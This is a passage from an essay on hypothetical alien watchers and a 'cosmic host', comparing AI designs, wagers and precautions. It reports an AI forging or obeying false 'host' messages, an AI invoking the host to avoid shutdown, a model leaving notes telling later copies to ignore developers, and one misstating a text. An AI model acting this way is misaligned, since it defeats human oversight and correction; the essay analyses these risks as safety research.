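Animals have been eating each other alive on Earth for over 500 million years. *What can we say about the cosmic host* includes preventing extreme suffering among the norms that cooperative minds might share. If the watchers could have relieved much of Earth's suffering with little effort and didn't, their inaction is much stronger evidence than their silence that they don't hold this norm. Suppose we start with even odds that they hold a norm of preventing extreme suffering wherever they can. If watchers with this norm had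 only a 5 percent chance of leaving Earth as it is, and watchers without it had a 95 percent chance, then the probability that they hold the norm falls to 5 percent.

The watchers might care about suffering but give more weight to a rule against interfering. Respect for free will, one reason Bostrom gives for a host's restraint, does little to explain why insects and fish are left to suffer. The watchers may also be a single probe that can only observe, in which case we can't infer anything from its inaction.

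An AI should be particularly careful about copying the watchers. A rule that strangers shouldn't interfere with a planet doesn't permit its inhabitants to neglect each other. Even if the host approved of the watchers' restraint, it might expect humans, or an AI they built, to relieve the suffering that the watchers left alone.

#### Leaving resources unused

Watchers might leave stars unused because they love wilderness, plan to use the stars later, are banned from using them, or have no interest in them. The unused stars are some evidence against Bostrom's guess that under cosmic norms civilizations should secure resources and place them under the host's control, unless the watchers regard the stars as already secured.

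An old rule isn't necessarily a wise one. In his essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a very old, stable and centralized civilization might have atrophied and become much less flexible. It could be enforcing a ban whose purpose nobody remembers.

#### Limits of the inference

Even if we worked out the watchers' norms, we would know the norms of only one power. Because of the selection effect Hanson describes, their restraint towards us is also a poor guide to how other advanced civilizations behave.

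We would also see only how the watchers behave near us. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that distant parties can verify each other's conduct only where their territories meet, so norms between them may cover little beyond conduct there. A ban on building here could apply only near borders, while the watchers build on an enormous scale deep inside their own territory.

Some of the watchers' conduct might also be for show. In Hanson's scenario, the aliens give us impressive glimpses of themselves so that we will imitate them. An AI that inferred cosmic norms from those glimpses would be learning what the aliens wanted it to believe.

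Seeing the watchers follow a rule that disadvantaged them, or accept someone else's ruling against them, would be much better evidence. Seeing two powers with separate origins enforce the same rule would be better still. We are unlikely to see any of this from inside the solar system.

### Four designs facing one demand

Suppose an aligned superintelligence on Earth is preparing its first interstellar probes when the previously silent watchers demand that expansion stop at the solar system. They give no reasons and no proof that anyone else agrees. People could have built the AI in at least four ways.

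| Design | If the watchers can enforce the demand | If they are one old probe that the AI could disable |
|---|---|---|
| Serves human wishes only | Stops, unless people prefer to gamble | Disables the probe if people want that |
| Serves human wishes but never takes by force what others hold | Stops | Leaves the probe alone and may launch towards stars that nobody holds |
| Follows inferred cosmic norms | Stops, unless it thinks the host wants it to resist | Obeys or defies the probe, depending on whom it seems to represent |
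| Keeps options open until more is known | Stops and asks questions | Postpones launches and asks questions |

#### Serving human wishes only

This AI would treat the demand as an obstacle and consult the people it served. Its choice would depend almost entirely on their attitude to risk. The Sun is one of about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, so someone who only wanted to maximize humanity's expected number of stars would defy the watchers for a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning the whole supercluster. Most people would not risk eight billion lives on those odds, and the Sun alone could support far more simulated people than most of us feel we need.

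Such an AI is safe for its neighbours only while its users are weak or easily satisfied. If it found that the only watcher was an ageing probe, it would have no reason of its own to leave the probe alone.

#### Never taking by force what others hold

The second AI would also serve people, but it would refuse to rob anyone for them. It wouldn't need to know whether the watchers speak for the host, because it wouldn't rob an isolated civilization either.

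The rule is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as holding a star. The law of occupation offers a standard. Under the Hague rules, as the ICRC sets them out, occupation extends only to territory where an army has established its authority and can exercise it. By that standard, watchers with a guard at every star hold those stars. A lone probe near Earth that claims the galaxy holds almost none of it, so in that case the AI could send probes to empty systems without taking anything. The watchers might still consider the launch a violation and strike, so the rule settles what the AI may do to others but not how much danger it should accept on our behalf.

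#### Following inferred cosmic norms

An AI that followed inferred norms could be either the most obedient of the four or the most defiant. It would willingly stay at home, even where nobody could see it and even if humans objected, if it concluded that the watchers were enforcing a genuine norm of the host. But if it concluded that the watchers were breaking the host's norms, and that the host wanted resources brought under those norms, it might expand against the wishes of both the watchers and humanity.

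The evidence for this choice would be weak for all the reasons above. A small change in the AI's estimate of who the watchers are could switch it from complete submission to war.

#### Keeping options open

The fourth AI would stop without promising to stop permanently, following Bostrom's suggestion to keep resources in reserve. Waiting would do little harm compared with a war, which could destroy everything, and a launch would be hard to undo.

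The watchers might not be satisfied, though. If they demanded a permanent promise, this AI could not honestly give one. If it kept its factories ready, watchers who wanted to prevent rivals would see preparations for a breakout. The AI might also never learn enough to decide, and keeping its options open would then amount to obeying forever without having chosen to.

All four designs would probably stay at home if the watchers could plainly enforce their demand and people valued their lives. They differ mostly when the watchers are weak. In that case, refusing to take things by force and keeping options open work well together, because neither depends on knowing whom the watchers represent. Loyalty to humans is still necessary, since an AI could leave every alien alone and still treat us terribly.

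### The dangers of an AI that defers

An AI that gave real weight to the host would have a weakness that others could exploit, and so could the AI itself.

#### False claims to speak for the host

Any watchers who wanted obedience would gain by claiming the host's backing. If genuine representatives and impostors were equally likely to make the claim, hearing it should not change anybody's estimate of whether the watchers represent the host. A display of power wouldn't help either, because both could produce one. Checking with another member of the host could take thousands of years.

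People could also forge a message that claims to speak for the cosmic host, as in the "False God Exploit" that Gemini described. Real watchers would make this easier, because such a message is more believable once people know that aliens are nearby.

#### Norms that are hostile to humans

A genuine message from the host could be worse for us than a forged one. Bostrom notes that if the host consists of superintelligences that each want as much reward as possible for themselves, they would gain little from another AI that wanted reward for itself. They might prefer us to build one that wanted them to have the reward. An AI that obeyed them completely would protect humans only if the host cared about us.

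One safeguard is a firm prohibition that cosmic reasoning can't override. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* includes a small test of this idea, using an invented scenario in which trillions of simulated beings suffer intensely. Without any principles, several models chose the option that served the host. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all switched to reducing the suffering after reading principles that gave the host a 90 percent chance of existing but put preventing severe suffering above everything else.

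A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that reasons step by step also switched, on the grounds that similar agents everywhere would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation if they accepted suffering as collateral damage. The version without step-by-step reasoning stayed with the host. This is a single scenario with a handful of runs, but it suggests that a clear prohibition can hold even when the surrounding text encourages deference.

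#### The host as an excuse

An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down could decide that the host needed it to stay on. No human could disprove this, and the AI might sincerely believe it. Bostrom's ideal AI would switch itself off if it thought the host preferred that, but the same reasoning could lead a less ideal AI to stay on.

Belief in the host can also grow without new evidence. The same project had Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 discuss principles that gave the host roughly a 10 percent chance of existing. In both runs, Gemini insisted that the text expressed about 90 percent certainty. The other two quoted the actual wording, and in one run Gemini accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The experimenter could not reproduce this in late March 2026 and says it may have been a quirk of a model Google had just retired.

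An AI could pass such a mistake on to its successors. Agents on long tasks write summaries for the next copy of themselves to work from. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model occasionally put instructions in these summaries telling the next copy to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found no sign that this earned the model any reward and suspects a bug. A note mistakenly saying that the host had spoken could be passed on the same way, and later copies might have nothing else to check it against.

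It is hard to tell whether today's models would be tempted. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project page for these tests, describes how six simulated delegates with different ethical views, one of them representing the host, produced the principles by amending a set of rules. The host's delegate had anywhere from none to 90 percent of the voting weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro, moved 12 points towards the host after reading the 90 percent version, compared with 17 for its predecessor. But both models moved about 25 points when the principles left out aliens and kept only the reasoning about shared policies. Safety training may have taught the newer model to distrust talk of cosmic powers without affecting the way of thinking that leads to deference.

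In longer conversations, the models' answers mostly converged on a cautious strategy of not broadcasting, not expanding aggressively, and developing at home before reaching outward. Such deference would do little harm.

Developers could build on this by letting an AI treat inferred norms only as reasons for restraint. The possibility of a host could be a reason for the AI to advise against launching probes or seizing resources, and humans would decide what to do. It could never be a reason to resist being switched off, deceive people or harm them. Such an AI would fail a host that really did want something drastic from us. But the rule would give forgers and hostile aliens much less to exploit, and it would limit the damage from the AI's own mistakes.

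## How to act when the probability is small

An AI that treats a possible cosmic host only as a reason for restraint loses little if there is no host. Most other precautions require some sacrifice, and people have to choose among them while the chance that anyone is watching is probably far below 1 percent.

Human survival is worth 1 if nobody else holds the region, and 0.007 in the earlier example of watchers who allow us 1 percent of it. If *p* is the probability that such watchers exist, the expected value of survival is

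(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.007.

Vinding estimates that *p* is 0.1 percent if nobody has seen anything truly unusual. Survival is then worth 0.999 + 0.000007, or about 0.999. If *p* is 30 percent, survival is worth 0.7 + 0.0021, or about 0.702.

The same discount applies to every project whose value comes from the long-term human future. Nobody can compare preventing extinction with curing malaria to within a tenth of a percent, so a 0.1 percent chance of watchers can't reorder anyone's priorities. Even a 30 percent chance would only reorder projects that were already close in value. The value of survival halves when *p* reaches about 50 percent, and falls to a tenth at about 91 percent. A small chance that watchers control the region hardly affects a strategy built on the cosmic endowment, though we would have to rethink that strategy if we knew they did.

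These calculations treat watchers only as rivals for territory. A small probability could still matter if watchers might destroy us, or if we could do enormous good by influencing them.

### Two wagers

Some people would ignore watchers altogether. Our choices matter most if we control the long-term future, so perhaps we should plan for that case. Vinding calls this wager sensible, and the numbers support it. Even if *p* is 30 percent, the empty universe accounts for 0.7 of the 0.7021 expected value of survival, or 99.7 percent. If *p* is 90 percent, it still accounts for about 94 percent.

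This is a reason to concentrate on the case where the universe is empty when looking for ways to do good. But it is still unsafe to ignore watchers when launching something that might get eight billion people killed.

Vinding also describes, but does not endorse, a wager in the opposite direction. If watchers exist, they are already a cosmic power, while humans may never leave the solar system. Influencing the watchers slightly might therefore do more good than trying to steer humanity.

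Let *H* be the good we could do by steering a human-controlled future if we are alone, and *W* the good we could do by influencing watchers if they exist. Each is our influence multiplied by what is at stake. The counter-wager wins if

*W* / *H* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *p* is 0.1 percent, *W* has to be 999 times as large as *H*.

Territory is unlikely to supply that factor, because humans in an empty universe could eventually settle much of what the watchers would otherwise hold. The risk that humans never get that far could supply part of it. If humans have a 10 percent chance of getting that far, our influence on the watchers would have to be only about 100 times our influence on our descendants. Neglect might supply some more, since Vinding says that virtually nobody works on these questions from an altruistic perspective, and one more researcher might therefore make an unusually large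 difference.

But we also have to push the watchers in the right direction. If our chance of doing so is only 51 percent, our influence on them would have to be about 5,000 times our influence on our descendants, which is hard to believe. If *p* were 17 percent, the same assumptions would require a factor of only about 24, and the counter-wager would deserve serious attention.

Vinding thinks it may be worth extending the argument to all aliens who might ever learn about us. The chance that some of them will find our traces one day is presumably much higher than 0.1 percent. If it is 50 percent, *W* only has to exceed *H*. However, we would probably have much less influence on aliens who find our records in a billion years than on watchers studying us now.

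### The leverage penalty

The wager for acting as if we were alone depends on the claim that people alive today can help decide the fate of perhaps 10⁵⁸ future lives. People who apply a leverage penalty assign a lower prior probability to any claim of such large influence.

If 10⁵⁸ people will ever live, only the first 10¹¹ or so, roughly the number born up to now, live early enough to affect whether the rest exist. A person picked at random would have a chance of 10¹¹ / 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻⁴⁷ of being one of them. By this argument, the more lives a hypothesis makes depend on us, the lower the probability we should give it before looking at the evidence.

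Survival is worth about 143 times as much in an empty universe as in one where watchers hold the region, so a penalty of this kind would divide the odds of an empty universe by about 143. A 0.1 percent chance of watchers would become about 12.5 percent. The empty universe would still contribute about 1,000 times as much to the expected value of survival as the watched one, down from about 143,000 times without the penalty. The penalty weakens the wager for acting as if we were alone but doesn't reverse it.

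It would be strange to raise the probability of watchers from 0.1 to 12.5 percent without any new astronomical evidence. We could also have less influence than we seem to for other reasons. Vinding mentions that we might live in a simulation, or that many different agents might shape a large future. If the penalty is right, these possibilities should share the increase in probability with quiet alien expansion.

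Evidence can also overcome a large penalty. Any particular sequence of 156 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, yet anyone with a coin can produce such a sequence in a few minutes. We see a single inhabited planet with no settlements beyond it. Very few of 10⁵⁸ lives would see this, so it is strong evidence that we are among the earliest. But people on a young planet under observation would see much the same, so it doesn't show that nobody else was earlier.

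The penalty is a response to a puzzle about tiny probabilities with vast stakes. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* quotes one version, in which a shabby stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to do a googolplex's worth of good, using powers from outside our simulated world. A googolplex is so large that paying seems worthwhile even if the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is only one in a trillion. You can refuse by setting the chance at about one in a googolplex, but then no evidence could change your mind, even if the stranger tore open the sky. You would also have to reject any theory of physics that allowed us to have that many descendants, no matter how well it fitted the data.

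A 0.1 percent chance of watchers is nothing like this. Engineers and insurers routinely deal with such probabilities, and Vinding's estimate doesn't depend on how much is at stake. He thinks even a 1 in 10,000 chance would make the subject worth exploring, though he doesn't claim it should necessarily weigh heavily in decisions. He also cites research on "belief digitization", people's tendency to consider only the most likely hypothesis and treat all others as false, which would make a risk analysis practically useless.

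Plans to improve the watchers' conduct are more like the stranger's offer. To justify one, we have to multiply the 0.1 percent by guesses about the watchers' motives, how much our behaviour would change them and whether the change would be good, and then by a vast number of galaxies. A modest error in any of these guesses can reverse the conclusion. We have a much better idea of what we would give up by taking a precaution, so a small probability is a better reason for precautions than for attempts to steer the watchers.

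### Actions that could work either way

Suppose a precaution costs *c* if nobody is there and does an amount of good *b* if watchers are. It is worthwhile if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If the probability of a watcher, *p*, is 0.1 percent, a precaution's benefit if there is a watcher has to be at least 999 times the loss it causes if there isn't. A precaution worth taking even in an empty universe meets this test easily, as long as it does no great harm if there is a watcher.

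| Action | If watchers are here | Cost if nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of misaligned AI | May stop an AI from provoking them | None beyond work already worth doing |
| Delay self-replicating probes | Avoids crossing an unknown limit | A billionth of the endowment a year, and a possible backup |
| Make AI cooperative | Lowers the risk of conflict | Almost nothing |
| Make AI easy to satisfy | Lets it accept a small share | Possibly most of the endowment |
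| Avoid provocation | May prevent an attack | Slightly weaker air defence |
| Observe more carefully | May reveal them before we act | Money and researchers' time |
| Agree who speaks for Earth | Prevents rival or reckless answers | Some diplomatic effort |

Reducing the risk of misaligned AI is the easiest choice, because it is very valuable even if there are no aliens. But alignment alone would not satisfy watchers who object to any rival, so people would also need to be able to stop their AI from launching things into space.

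#### Delaying probes

Nobody can build a self-replicating interstellar probe yet, but the choice could come within decades, or sooner if a superintelligence does the engineering.

Suppose that, if watchers exist, there is a 10 percent chance that they would respond to a launch by destroying us. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the launch has a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone, which is 800,000 deaths on average. In terms of the endowment, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.007 = 7 × 10⁻⁷. By Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting a century loses about 10⁻⁷ of the endowment. Waiting that long is therefore worthwhile if it would remove at least a seventh of the danger, perhaps by giving us time to search the solar system. If *p* is only 0.001 percent, even removing all of the danger would justify waiting at most seven years.

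The greater drawback of delay is that the probes might be needed as a backup. Someone who adds up future lives should launch immediately if there is more than about a one-in-a-million chance that the probes would save the human future from a disaster during that century. But the probes Ivliev describes carry no passengers, so the backup would do almost nothing for people now alive. For someone who cares mainly about those people, 800,000 expected deaths are a good reason to wait.

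Settlements and archives within the solar system would protect against many of the same disasters that interstellar probes would, without sending self-copying machines to other stars. They would protect less well against a misaligned AI, but an AI that could destroy them could probably chase the probes too. People who want to delay the probes should therefore build these backups first.

#### Cooperative AI and easily satisfied AI

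An AI that keeps its agreements and never takes by force what others hold would lose almost nothing if aliens did not exist, because there would be none to rob. The same disposition would protect people on Earth.

An AI satisfied with a single galaxy could leave billions of others unused, a nearly total loss for someone who adds up lives. In the example, such an AI could secure at most a 1 percent share for us from watchers, which has an expected value of 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. Someone who adds up lives should therefore give up no more than about a hundred-thousandth of the endowment for that chance. People who would be nearly as happy with one galaxy as with a billion could accept a much more modest AI.

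An AI that needs little has less to gain from a risky attempt to take power from humans, which is a better reason to make AI easy to satisfy than the possibility of watching aliens. Developers could get most of this benefit while giving up less by building an AI that is cautious about seizing anything but can still use resources nobody holds when people ask it to.

#### Avoiding provocation

In a survey of catastrophic risks from unexplained objects, Turchin assumes that the 2004 Nimitz sighting was real and divides the possible explanations into three levels by how much they would change our picture of the world. Errors, hoaxes and lies would leave it unchanged, secret weapons or an unknown kind of ball lightning would add to it, and alien machines would overturn it. The explanations become less likely at each level, but their possible consequences grow. Turchin concludes that together they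 increase the risk of a global catastrophe.

His main advice is not to provoke anything. He is especially worried about lasers and other weapons that strike at or near the speed of light. A craft might dodge a missile but not a laser beam, so its owners would have to act before anyone fired. He also warns that if researchers tried to affect an object, perhaps with microwaves, an intelligence might mistake the experiment for an attack.

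Restraint makes sense even if every object has an ordinary explanation. Anti-aircraft guns fired at an unidentified object over Los Angeles in 1942, and Turchin counts three deaths. In a crisis, a country could mistake an unexplained object for an incoming missile and start a nuclear war. Air forces have to deal with real drones, so they can't ignore everything they fail to identify, but they would give up little by not firing on objects that threaten nobody.

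We should not be too reassured that nothing has attacked us. Turchin points out that wolves threaten travellers but not humanity, whereas nuclear weapons have killed very few people since Nagasaki yet endanger everyone. Likewise, visitors who occasionally harmed people would probably be less capable, and less dangerous overall, than visitors who had always left us alone.

Some of his other advice is worse. He suggests the best defence against hostile visitors would be to develop civilian technologies, such as advanced AI, that people could quickly turn into weapons, while hiding information and ridiculing witnesses so that the visitors thought nobody believed in them. Watchers who can read our communications would probably not be fooled. If there are no aliens, this policy would speed up a dangerous technology and make governments less honest for no benefit.

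#### Looking before acting

Better observation might show whether any of the other precautions is necessary. But a search that finds nothing would usually lower *p* only slightly. If the search had a 10 percent chance of detecting watchers who are here, *p* would fall from 0.1 to 0.09 percent. Searching is still worthwhile if it is cheap, and telescopes that could find a probe can also find asteroids.

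Turchin fears that the subject could divert money and attention from dangers such as AI and climate change, which is a good reason to keep the budget small. He also thinks research on the risks should wait for evidence that convinces governments and the public, such as live television coverage of a landing. But he calls the discovery itself a moment of global risk, and if he is right, waiting for a landing would leave no time to prepare.

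### Who would speak for Earth

Scientists have rules for what to do if they detect alien intelligence, but the rules would not help much with watchers.

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation, adopted its first declaration on the subject in 1989, for researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), an IAA committee drafted a supplement in 1995 about replying to a signal, and both documents went to the UN's committee on outer space in a position paper in 2000. The academy shortened the declaration in 2010, and a task group began revising it in 2022.

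The version now in force is the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. Researchers who think they have detected something should ask others to check it with different instruments. Once they have confirmed it, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Nobody should reply before international consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies. The academy also plans a permanent committee, including experts in law, ethics and social science, to advise after a detection, according to its press release *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026).

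The declaration has several gaps where watchers are concerned:

- It covers alien artefacts, but not unidentified phenomena in Earth's atmosphere. An alien probe on the Moon would fall under it, and the same probe over the Pacific might not.
- It covers replies to a confirmed detection, but not messages that people send into space in the hope of an answer.
- It leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement, more than 30 years after the first draft on replies.
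- It guides SETI researchers. A navy, a space company or an AI system that made contact first would have no part in it.

None of this is law, and a professional academy's declaration can't create binding rules. Bohlander's *Supporting the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, written evidence to the House of Lords in April 2025, lists questions that no legally binding rules cover: who announces a discovery, who decides on a reply, who may exploit alien technology, how to fight a hostile visitor, and what humans should ask for in negotiations with a friendly one.

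The rule against replying also assumes there is time to consult. *What Happens After First Contact* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) presents a talk by the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who helped lead the revision, as a case for slowing down. Slowing down suits a signal from a thousand light years away, since the senders would not notice a decade's delay. But watchers in the solar system might demand an answer within days, and could treat silence as a refusal.

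Governments could prepare a holding reply in advance, perhaps saying that we have understood the message, are consulting, and will launch nothing in the meantime. They could also agree that no country, company or AI system may make promises for the rest of humanity. If no aliens are watching, this would take only a few meetings, and the agreement would still be useful if astronomers ever received a distant signal. Turchin doubts that unequal powers can negotiate, but even a weak party does better if its members don't give contradictory answers.

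### What should change the plan

The next table gives rough effects of possible discoveries, starting from Vinding's estimates. The figures for life elsewhere, the search and the artefact are guesses. For the counter-wager to win, the good we could do by influencing watchers must be some multiple of the good we could do by steering a human future. The last column gives that multiple.

| Observation | Probability of watchers | Value of human survival | Factor needed |
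|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing truly unusual so far | 0.1% | 0.999 | 999 |
| Thorough search finds nothing | 0.05% | 0.9995 | 1,999 |
| Life with a separate origin near another star | 0.3% | 0.997 | 332 |
| Verified object beyond human technology | 17% | 0.83 | 4.9 |
| Alien artefact of unknown age | 30% | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| Open contact with watchers who control the region | Nearly 100% | 0.007 | Almost 0 |

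More unresolved reports should change nothing, because poor data produce them whether or not aliens are here. Most government files should change nothing either. CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026) describes a September batch that included papers from a programme studying aerospace threats, which governments would study even if there were no aliens.

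If several independent instruments recorded an object that no human technology could explain, Vinding's probability of an alien presence would rise to 17 percent. Governments should then stop any plans for self-replicating probes, decide who may reply to the aliens, and pay for a serious search. Long-term projects would lose only about a sixth of their value, so most people could continue their current work. Someone whose prior was a hundred times lower than Vinding's would still have little reason to go beyond the cheap precautions.

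An alien artefact would prove that aliens had been here, whatever prior we started with, but not that they were still watching. The 30 percent estimate for that depends on what we found. A dead probe that had been on the Moon for a billion years might lower it to a few percent, while one still drawing power would raise it to nearly 100 percent.

Some events should make us less cautious. If people launched a small probe with a strict limit on copying itself and nothing happened, they should lower the probability they assign to watchers who object to such probes, perhaps by a factor of ten if they had expected a quick response. But they should not lower it for watchers who object only to large projects, or who never act.
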